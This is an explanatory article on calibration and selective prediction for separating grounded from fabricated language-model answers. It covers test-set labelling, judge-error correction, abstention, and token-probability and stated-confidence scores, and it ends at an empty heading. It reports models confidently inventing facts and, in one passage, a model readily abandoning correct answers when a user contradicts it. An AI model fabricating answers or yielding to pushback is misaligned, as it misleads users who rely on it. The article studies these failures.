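# Calibration and selective prediction for telling grounded from fabricated model answers

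## What grounded, fabricated and calibrated mean

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions by producing new text. Some of its answers state things a source could confirm, and others are made up. Calibration is a statistical method that adjusts a score attached to each answer to match how often answers with that score are right. Selective prediction, also a statistical method, uses the score to decide which answers to give and which to withhold. Both ideas are decades older than language models, and researchers now apply them to models because it is hard to tell from an answer's wording whether it is made up.

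In an example from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) show a system answering that George Harrison's first solo album was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. They pair the answer with a Wikipedia paragraph that gives the same title and date. When ChatGPT was asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. Both answers are short, specific and dated, but the dissertation title is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the question to three popular models, none of which searched the web, and got three different titles from three universities. No model gave the right title or year.

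Nothing in the style of the two replies tells them apart. As Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, point out, current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output looks plausible on its surface. The distinction has to come from outside the prose. A *grounded* answer is one whose claims an identifiable source supports. A *fabricated* answer presents as fact something that no source supports. (Researchers also use the word "hallucination", for several different things.)

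### Support and truth

Rashkin and colleagues give a workable test of support, which is whether a reader would affirm "According to P, s" for a passage P and a statement s. The passage need not contain the statement word for word. The Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943, so a reader can affirm that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out. The test doesn't cover whether the paragraph is right, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to separate measures of source quality. A statement can therefore be supported or unsupported, and in either case true or false, which gives four cases.

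| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| A source supports it | Humans use all of their brain, with an article debunking the ten-per-cent myth | Red Bull gives you wings, with a page that reports the slogan |
| No source supports it | A guessed birthday that happens to be right | An invented dissertation title |

The examples in the top row come from GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers a question and supports the answer with a verbatim quote from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), human raters accepted the Red Bull answer as supported. They also accepted the answer that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, which came with a quote about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Those sources are figurative or describe fiction, but a source can also be simply wrong. The grading instructions in *Emergent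 Unfaithfulness* (2026) use the example of a document that states 2+2=5. An answer that repeats this has a source but is false. If a model instead answers that the study confirmed 2+2=4, the instructions count it as a failure, because the document doesn't support the answer even though the arithmetic is right.

Lucky guesses belong in the remaining cell. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A model that keeps guessing will be right about once in 365 tries, and a grader who looks only at the date will mark that answer correct, even though it is still a fabrication by the definition above. Not every true answer without a source is a guess, though. Menick and colleagues mention the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which nobody doubts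 even though no short quotation establishes it.

The gap between how often answers are supported and how often they are true depends on the questions. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark built around common human falsehoods that counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported by their quotes, but judged only 22.4% true. So at least 37 in every 100 answers had an acceptable supporting quote but were not judged true. The benchmark is adversarial, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary questions. Part of the cause would remain, however, because few pages deny false claims such as that Red Bull makes wings grow, and a system that must quote something therefore has little true to quote.

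A score for correctness therefore differs from a score for grounding. A score fitted to correctness groups the birthday guessed correctly with the documented fact, and the faithful quotation of a bad source with the invention. A score fitted to support instead groups the quotation with the documented fact, and the guess with the invention. The choice between them hardly matters where nearly all answers are either supported and true or unsupported and false, but on questions like those in TruthfulQA it changes the label of more than a third of the answers.

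### Answers from memory and answers from documents

When a model answers from memory, there is no attached source to check the answer against. Researchers instead compare the answer with a reference answer, grade it correct or incorrect, and use correctness as a proxy for grounding. The proxy is more reliable for incorrect answers. Kalai and colleagues, who analyse plausible falsehoods, observe that their result also covers the rival definition of hallucination as text not grounded in the training data or the prompt, provided the training data contain no errors, because a false statement cannot be grounded in correct data. A correct answer, however, may restate many training documents or be a lucky guess, and it receives the same grade in both cases.

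Other systems must base their answers on documents that a user supplies or a search engine retrieves, so a grader can check directly whether those documents support an answer. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) defines faithfulness as consistency with a specified set of documents. It treats truthfulness as the special case in which the documents are a collection of true world knowledge. Nobody has such a collection, and the paper concedes that even trusted publishers make mistakes.

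Studies in this setting still differ in what raters are asked to judge. The "According to P" test does not require the answer to be true. Menick and colleagues told their raters that the evidence must be enough to convince them that the whole answer is true, and that an answer they knew to be false was not supported. A faithful quotation from a mistaken source therefore passes the "According to P" test but fails the stricter one if the rater knows the source is wrong. Raters accepted the Red Bull answer even under the stricter wording, although their comments suggest that they could see it was not literally true.

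Models can also answer from memory when given a document. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier findings that this often lets them answer correctly even when the supplied context is insufficient. A grader who checks correctness will credit such an answer even though the model didn't get it from the document. A quotation beside the answer doesn't show that the answer came from the quoted text either. GopherCite's training rewards agreement between answer and quote, and Menick and colleagues don't try to guarantee that the quote describes why the model produced the claim. Support is a relation between a claim and a text, so a reader can check it without knowing how the model works internally.

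### The terms for scoring and declining

A *confidence score* is a number assigned to an answer. It should rise with the chance that the answer is right or, if the score is designed to track support, with the chance that the answer is supported. The score need not be a probability. GopherCite's raw scores, for example, are not probabilities. They come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers human raters would prefer.

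*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hundred predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. Calibration describes a collection of answers, so a single wrong answer with a score of 0.8 doesn't show that the score was miscalibrated. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank good answers above bad ones, regardless of the scores' actual values.

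A score can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them without being calibrated. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a forecaster gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. But since all the answers have the same score, any threshold accepts or rejects all 100 together. Now suppose another forecaster gives 0.6 to each right answer and 0.5 to each wrong one. These scores are poorly calibrated, since the answers at 0.6 are always right and those at 0.5 are always wrong, but a threshold of 0.55 separates the two groups perfectly. The two properties therefore need separate measures, usually expected calibration error for calibration and AUROC for separation.

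*Abstention* means declining to answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats it as a spectrum from a plain "I don't know" to partial abstention, where a model declines and then offers a guess. Anyone who counts abstentions has to decide whether to include such replies. In *selective prediction*, the system answers when the score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are bad.

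GopherCite illustrates the trade-off between coverage and selective risk, counting an answer as good if raters found it plausible and supported. When the system answered all 115 fact-seeking questions, 80% of its answers were good, so selective risk was 20%. When it answered only the 70% of questions with the highest reward scores, about 90% were good, and selective risk fell to about 10%. To achieve this, it withheld roughly 35 answers, of which about 15 were bad and 20 were good. Losing those good answers may be acceptable in a clinic, but not where wrong answers do little harm.

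A model can lower its selective risk by answering fewer questions. *TruthfulQA* defines truthfulness so that a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. Selective risk should therefore be reported with coverage, the share of questions the model answers. If declined questions go to a person, that person's errors also count toward the system's total.

### Where the ideas come from

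Weather forecasters worked on calibration long before neural networks existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, cites articles on the subject going back to 1906. He worried that scoring schemes tempted forecasters to hedge or game the score, and proposed a score based on the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 2 for the worst possible. In his table of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another does best by writing 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42; the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Like the constant 80%, the constant 0.3 is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which day to carry an umbrella. Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is "not sufficient" to show how useful forecasts are, and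 that the most useful ones generally lie near the extremes.

The option to decline comes from pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for rejecting a pattern instead of classifying it, and the resulting relation between errors and rejections. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener note that Chow's solutions assume the underlying probabilities are fully known. They adopted the term "selective classification" and asked what a learner can achieve when it has only examples. They found that in some cases, even without noise in the labels, a learner that must never err has to reject every input. Later work commonly tolerates some error. For example, one formulation in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets a target for selective risk and seeks the largest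 coverage that meets it.

Thresholds are simpler to set when a network's probabilities are well calibrated. A 2005 study found that neural networks typically were well calibrated on two-way classification, but Guo and colleagues later found that a modern network was overconfident. They compared a small five-layer network of an older design with a modern 110-layer network on the same image set. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Greater depth and width were associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown causes.

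Those networks chose from a fixed list of classes and attached a probability to the choice. A language model writes free text, so anyone who builds or judges a system has more to do, and the order matters. The first step is to label the answers, because the meaning of every later number depends on the labels. Most studies label answers as correct or incorrect, so a result about "reliability" may have nothing to do with whether a source supports the answer. The builder then needs a score for each answer, and can use the labels to calibrate the score and measure what it separates. Next, the builder sets a threshold, which requires deciding how much error to accept. Whether a model abstains unprompted depends on what its training and grading reward. Even a well-chosen threshold will pass *confident fabrications*, invented answers that score as high as typical grounded ones, so the builder also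 has to look for these and check claims against sources at the time of answering. The last step is to test the system with users, because a sound score helps only if readers can act on it.

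## Building a test set of grounded and fabricated answers

A grader can label a one-word answer good or bad as a whole. Longer answers mix supported statements with invented ones, so researchers usually split them into claims and label each one. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in detail in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They collected 170 answers from eleven models to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and labelled 1,913 claims, about eleven per answer.

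### From an answer to labelled claims

The first step is to split the answer into claims. *CLATTER* (2025) defines a claim as a statement that a reader can check as true or false against a document, and that can't be divided into smaller statements that are themselves true or false. Each claim also has to make sense alone, so the splitter replaces pronouns with names and adds any dates or causes that the original sentence left to context. The procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the splitter return "No verifiable claim" and stop when a sentence contains nothing to check.

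The second step is to decide which sources count, before looking at any evidence. Niwa and colleagues listed 1,397 web domains, including sites run by government bodies, universities, companies and newspapers, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. They left out two fact-checking sites because their articles might state the verdict. A program then searched for each claim and kept up to ten pages from the listed domains, and three annotators read the same pages. The builder also needs a rule for conflicting sources. *DeepFact* (2026) counts a sentence as supported only if no equally or more credible source contradicts any part of it.

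Next, the annotators label each claim as supported if the pages back it, contradicted if the pages conflict with it, and not found if the pages do neither. In Niwa and colleagues' set, 49% of claims were supported, 13% contradicted and 29% not found. The remaining 9% were opinions and other statements that nobody could check.

One of their questions was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model answered that it normally incurs a fee, and gave 119 as the number to call. Suppose the answer had also cited a survey and admitted a gap:

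> Calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. The number is 119. A 2019 survey by the Morita Institute found that most residents know this number. I don't know what the hospital will charge.

| Claim after splitting | What the allowed pages contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee | A statement that users currently bear no charge | Contradicted |
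| The number for requesting an ambulance in Japan is 119 | An official page with the number | Supported |
| A 2019 Morita Institute survey found that most residents of Japan know that 119 is the ambulance number | Nothing about the survey or the institute | Not found |
| None (the hospital's charge) | Not applicable | Abstained |

The fee and the survey could both be labelled "fabricated", because no source supports either. The label is safer for the fee, since a page contradicts it. "Not found" means only that the claim was absent from the pages someone read. In Niwa and colleagues' study, that was at most ten pages and no PDFs. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that human annotators who read web evidence confirmed 97% of an automatic checker's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A builder should therefore search again before labelling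 a missing claim fabricated. This second search is easiest for references, because a catalogue will usually show whether an institute or a survey exists.

Some studies need one label for the whole answer. *DeepFact* labels a sentence contradictory if any of its claims is contradicted, inconclusive if any is unresolved, and supported otherwise. Under that rule, the ambulance answer is contradictory even though the phone number is right. The rule also makes longer answers less likely to count as supported. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of support, an answer with eleven claims would be fully supported only 57% of the time. A test of confidence scores should therefore compare answer scores with answer labels, and claim scores with claim labels.

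Abstentions need their own column, separate from wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Counting the refusals as errors gives an error rate of 40%, but only 25% of the answers the model gave were wrong. A model that declined nothing and invented 40 answers would have the same 40% error rate. The AA-Omniscience benchmark depends on this distinction because it penalises wrong answers but not refusals.

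### Questions with no true answer

Checking claims by hand is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim. Asking the model about something that doesn't exist is cheaper, because any description of it must be invented, so the grader only has to decide whether the model described it or declined.

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 such items by recombining pieces of real names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and pieces of real conference titles became "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any name that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A few of the remaining names may still exist, particularly any coined after 2023, when the collection ends.

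Models failed to abstain more often when the question assumed that an invented term existed. When Jung and Gonen asked six small open models whether the term existed, the models failed to abstain 16% of the time on average. When they asked what it meant, the figure was 33%. The gap was wider for GPT-OSS 20B, a model that reasons before it answers. At its low reasoning setting, it failed on 4% of questions about existence and 55% of questions about meaning. A test set with only "Does X exist?" questions will make a model look safer than it is.

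The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany hosts a similar test about bacteria. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, invented 200 species names in four sets of fifty:

- two English words, such as *Crimson Horizon*
- two Latin words, such as *Corpus magnum*
- a real genus with an invented species, such as *Escherichia phantasmus*
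- an invented genus with a real species, such as *Pseudobacterium coli*

Each of 57 models had to rate its knowledge of each name as "limited", "intermediate" or "extensive". Two of the three prompt versions also offered "NA" for no knowledge. A refusal or "NA" earned 3 points, "limited" 2, "intermediate" 1 and "extensive" 0, and the score was the average over all prompts.

Frontier models rated their knowledge as intermediate or extensive on at most 0.5% of prompts, and the weakest models did so on about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a failure, the range is about 0.5% to 92%. The scoring is lenient toward "limited" answers, since a model that gave that answer for all 200 species would still average 2 out of 3. The prompt without "NA" is harsh, because a model that follows the instructions has to claim some knowledge. Münch and colleagues haven't published a paper on the test, and their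 site lists its DOI as "coming soon".

The models in this test rated their own knowledge of the bacteria but wrote nothing about them. The test therefore measures claimed knowledge, and a model that picks "NA" might still invent a habitat for the same species if a user asked where it lives. Jung and Gonen's results make that plausible, since their models did much worse when a question assumed that its subject was real.

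A model that declines every question also does well on invented names, so a test set needs real names too. In *PhantomBench*, models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. The correlation between abstention rates was 0.755 for invented and rare real concepts, but only 0.322 for invented and common ones. Results on invented names should therefore predict how often a model abstains on obscure subjects better than on everyday questions. They don't give an error rate even for obscure subjects, because a model that answers a question about a rare bacterium may be right. In a preprint on real microbial species, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2025) found that higher self-reported confidence went with higher accuracy, so a model's claim to know something can be informative when the subject exists.

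A score could also flag every imaginary bacterium and still miss invented details about real subjects. An unfamiliar name gives the model a cue that something is wrong, but the question about Adam Kalai's dissertation contained no such cue. Kalai and his dissertation are both real, and only the title in the answer was invented.

Other items ask about real things but have no valid answer. For example, the question "Who won the marathon at the 1916 Olympics?" has no answer because the Games were cancelled. The best reply says so, but a grader who treats every substantive reply as an invention will mark that reply wrong. Researchers have also used questions of this kind about Saudi and EU law. When the model works from a supplied document, the builder can ask for a fact that the document omits, but the model may then answer correctly from memory.

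Replies in which the model declines to answer also need to be read. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions and found false or invented information in 17% of them, typically about a related concept. The record for each abstention should show that the model declined and label any other claims in the reply.

### Errors in the labels

Most test sets are too large for people to label every answer, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with a human annotator on 900 answers to questions from three standard sets. The human marked an answer as bad if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a false specific claim, so these labels measure correctness rather than support. A second annotator relabelled 300 of the answers, and the two annotators had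 a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judges' labels depended heavily on the prompt. One prompt led the judge to treat any detail that wasn't in the short reference answer as a hallucination. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the human had accepted from one model, often because an answer added correct details. With a prompt that counted only contradictions and false claims, it flagged 40 of the 147 and missed 17 of the 153 bad answers. Claude Opus 4.7 made only 28 false alarms with the first prompt. A builder therefore can't predict how a particular judge will apply a prompt without testing it against human labels.

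Even a judge with the right instructions can badly distort the measured rate of a rare event. Suppose 300 of 10,000 answers, or 3%, are fabricated, and the judge mislabels 5% of the fabricated answers and 5% of the grounded ones. It correctly flags 285 fabricated answers and wrongly flags 485 of the 9,700 grounded ones. The measured rate is 770 in 10,000, or 7.7%, and 63% of the flagged answers are grounded.

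Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for this. Write *p* for the measured rate, *q₁* for the share of fabrications that the judge flags, and *q₀* for the share of grounded answers that it passes. Then

true rate = (*p* + *q₀* − 1) / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.077 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 3%, the true rate. If the judge had instead flagged 3% of the answers, the formula would give −2.2%, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of grounded answers should flag about 5% even when nothing is fabricated. Flagging only 3% would suggest that the sample was small or that the judge makes fewer false alarms on these answers than on those used to measure its error rate, not that 3% of the answers were fabricated.

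The correction needs many human labels to estimate the judge's errors well. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 200 hand-labelled grounded answers would leave a margin of about ±3.3 percentage points in the example, which is larger than the fabrication rate itself. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,200 labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator approaches zero. When fabrications are rare, it usually takes less work to have people recheck everything the judge flags. In the example, they would check 770 answers and confirm 285 fabrications, or 2.85% of all answers. They can then check a smaller sample of unflagged answers to see whether the judge misses many fabrications.

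The formula corrects the overall rate but not the individual labels, so the judge's mistakes still affect any comparison of confidence scores by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the judge's mistakes were random, a score that separated the 300 fabrications perfectly would get an AUROC of only about 0.68 against the judge's labels.

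A model judge's mistakes often aren't random. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared several kinds of label error, each at 15%. Random errors made detectors look worse than they were, but labels from a language model made detectors based on language models look better, probably because the judge and the detector make some of the same mistakes.

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two ways of giving a model its sources. The current version withdraws the first version's conclusion about why one system did better, because the automatic scoring had been truncated. The scorer must now agree with two outside annotators on at least 70% of a sample, with a kappa of at least 0.40. That standard may be enough to compare two systems that differ widely, but it is far too loose to measure a rate of 3%.

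Human labels also go out of date. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of their questions, such as whether a company sells a particular app, had answers that could change over time. If the stored answer is old, the grader will mark a model with newer information as wrong. The team recorded the date on which they collected the evidence for each claim, and the label applies to that date unless the claim names another. These dates show which items need rechecking.

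Annotators also disagree, mostly over borderline cases. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a model judge rated 70 pairs of medical claims and quotations as fully supported, partially supported or neither. Each pair of raters agreed on 89% to 91% of the items, and 18 of the 20 disagreements were between neighbouring labels. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. A majority vote hides such cases. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) instead corrects clear labelling errors and moves ambiguous items into a separate set, so that a detector isn't penalised on items that people can't settle.

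Agreement figures also depend on the annotators' task. When Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims, all the labels matched for 94% of the claims. But the new annotators received the passage that the first ones had used, so the check tested how they read the evidence, not whether they would have found it.

### Detectors that learn the benchmark

Even with correct labels, a test set can mislead if its grounded and fabricated answers also differ in some way unrelated to grounding. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for this problem in six existing test sets, using 22 detection methods and twelve open models. It ran all the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on the other eleven models.

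In four of the test sets, the text fed to the model contained both a correct answer and a false one. In the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, the model wrote its answer freely and a grader labelled it. As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored answers only by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answer. The table compares the AUROC of this control with that of two probes, DRIFT and SAPLMA, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

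| Test set | Answers already in the prompt? | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal | Yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | No | Not applicable | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A control that only compared words scored nearly perfectly on HaluEval. It used the reference answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have, so its success doesn't prove that DRIFT relied on the same cue. In a more direct test, the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, and DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

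Some of the paper's other numbers conflict. On RAGTruth, where experts labelled whether answers were faithful to the supplied passages, the text reports scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method, but the main table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The paper also describes the text control as near chance on HaluBench, but the table lists it at 0.77. The claim that no method works on RAGTruth is therefore doubtful until someone repeats the experiment. The drop on HaluEval doesn't depend on these figures.

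Hussain and Kantarcioglu propose three checks for any AUROC above 0.85. The detector should beat the text control by more than 0.05. The lower end of its 95% interval, found by resampling the test answers 1,000 times, must stay above 0.80. Its score should also fall to about 0.5 over 30 shuffles of the labels. Only three results passed, all on HaluBench.

However, an automatic judge labeled HaluBench, and none of these checks would reveal a detector that had learned the judge's labeling patterns. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench, and it scored 0.52 on RAGTruth. The two datasets also differ in subject matter, so the judge may not be the cause of that score. A builder could find out by having people relabel a few hundred HaluBench answers and scoring the same detector against the original and the new labels.

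## Obtaining a confidence score from a model

Labelled answers let a builder test a confidence score, but the score itself has to come from the model. There are four ways to get one:

- The model assigns a probability to each token it writes.
- It can state a confidence if a prompt asks for one.
- It can answer the same question several times, and a program can measure how far the answers agree.
- A classifier can read the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

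The level of access to a model often determines which method to use. Anyone who can send a prompt can ask for a stated confidence or for more answers. Token probabilities are available only if the provider returns them, and only someone who runs the model can read its activations.

### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer gets a tiny probability even if every word was an easy choice. To compare answers of different lengths, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, average the logarithms of the token probabilities:

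score = (1/*N*) × [log *P*(token 1) + … + log *P*(token *N*)]

Each probability depends on the question and on the tokens already written. A score near 0 means that every token had a high probability. Many studies report perplexity, which is the exponential of the negated score, so lower perplexity means higher confidence. This averaging has had some practical success, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that it has little theoretical justification.

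The average token log-probability depends on wording. Suppose a model is asked for the year of an album and gives the year it writes a probability of 0.3. If it replies with the year alone, as a single token, the score is ln 0.3, or −1.20. If it writes a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the score is −0.13. These scores convert to average probabilities of 0.30 and 0.88, although the doubt about the year is the same. The lowest token probability is 0.3 in both replies, which is why some detectors use the minimum instead of the average.

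Paraphrases also distort a confidence score based on the probability of a single reply. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give a 40% probability to "Paris", 30% to "It's Paris" and 30% to "France's capital Paris". The most likely reply then scores only 40%, even though all three name the same city.

The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant also affects these probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, to compare six open models before and after that training. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 74% to 79%, but calibration error grew from 0.06 to 0.11. For Gemma 3 27B,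 calibration error grew from 0.10 to 0.25. Calibration worsened in all six models, so a builder has to convert raw token probabilities before reading them as chances of being right.

Averaging also discards information about where in an answer the uncertainty occurred. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the whole sequence of token probabilities. At each token, it records the log-probabilities of the chosen token and the 19 most likely alternatives, along with five derived values, such as the chosen token's rank and the spread of probability among the alternatives. A small recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes this sequence forwards and backwards, like a time series, and outputs a probability that the response contains a hallucination.

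On probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT scored a macro-F1 of 0.67, while the best classifier that saw only summary statistics of the same probability sequence scored 0.43. Macro-F1 averages a detector's performance on hallucinated and faithful responses, so a detector can't score well by always giving the more common label. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so it can't explain much of the result.

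Those figures don't measure grounding or correctness alone, because the labels combine claims that a document doesn't support with mistakes in arithmetic and logic. The main test also used responses from various sources. Shapiro and colleagues fed each one through Llama and recorded the token probabilities, which isn't the same as measuring Llama's confidence in its own answer. When Llama wrote the answers itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, a reading test, but 0.65 on conversational questions and 0.59 on news summaries.

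The method achieved macro-F1 scores between 0.59 and 0.67 on eight open models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, but each model needed its own detector. The Llama detector's score fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when it was applied to probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen detector scored 0.51 on Llama, about what random guesses weighted by label frequency would score. Retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor, given enough labelled responses. HALT was trained on about 60,000.

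Sources disagree about how often commercial providers return log-probabilities. Shapiro and colleagues write that most modern interfaces return them, while *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as often unavailable for commercial frontier models. *LLMbench* (2026) lists OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini from version 2.0 as providing them. Since access can change between model versions, builders should check the exact model before relying on log-probabilities.

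### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses three forms of prompt. The first asks for an answer and a single confidence number, and the second asks for two candidate answers with a probability for each. The third asks for a list of candidates with probabilities that sum to 1, including "None of the above" for any answer not listed. A single number is the easiest to read, but the model can produce it without considering other answers. The full list requires the model to divide the probability between its chosen answer and the alternatives.

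Most of the 2026 evidence on large commercial models concerns stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated probabilities with a Brier score, which here runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst at 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either near 25% or above 80%. A Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences don't come from calibration alone.

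A quarter of the questions had answers that no model could reasonably know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models stated about 25% confidence on these, which is right for a guess among four options. That is encouraging for detecting fabrication, but the format helps, because a model can work out the chance of a correct guess from the number of options, which it can't do for an open question about a dissertation title.

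Results from document questions are less reassuring. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six commercial models 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, putting each question to each model three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 on all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, but 83% were right. A threshold of 90 would have withheld none of them. Fable 5's confidence scores were more useful. It was right on 95% of the 97 answers it rated 90 or higher, and on 65% of the 20 it rated 80 to 89.

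The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably smaller than it looks, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for using a different date format or abbreviation. With irrelevant documents added to the folder, 72% of wrong answers across all six models had a confidence of at least 80. Sánchez found that the share was still about 50% after a provisional regrading.

Asking a small open model how confident it is often gives almost no information about whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. For models of this size, token probabilities are therefore a better source of confidence scores than a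 stated number, if the builder can read them.

A model's stated confidence may also not predict whether it will keep its answer when a user disputes it. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stated higher confidence on correct answers than on incorrect ones, but it was extremely prone to changing its answer when a user contradicted it. The builder should record the confidence and the answer it refers to before the user challenges that answer.

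#### Asking whether an answer is true

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced a related method called P(True). The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer, and a request to judge whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true", so this method needs token probabilities and an extra prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version whose prompt also includes several alternative answers sampled from the model and up to 20 worked examples with known outcomes.

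In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, P(True) had a lower calibration error than a stated percentage for all six chat models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the error was 0.11 with P(True) and 0.41 with a stated percentage. Each model had to rate all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers it rated were wrong. The errors therefore reflect how much confidence a model gives to wrong answers, and they would be smaller on a normal set of mostly correct answers.

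The same study found that models rate an answer higher when it appears as their own. Placing an identical answer in the model's turn of the conversation rather than the user's raised confidence by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. A builder can easily reduce the effect by presenting the model's answer as though the user had written it. The study didn't include commercial models, so it is unknown how much they would benefit.

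These scores don't all measure the same thing. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them in Qwen2.5-14B across 16 combinations of task and prompt. Stated confidence rose with token-probability confidence in 15 of the 16. The relation between stated confidence and an entropy-based score, computed over the answer options, was weaker and often in the wrong direction. A builder can't assume that a threshold or a result for one score will hold for another.

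#### Rating the question before answering

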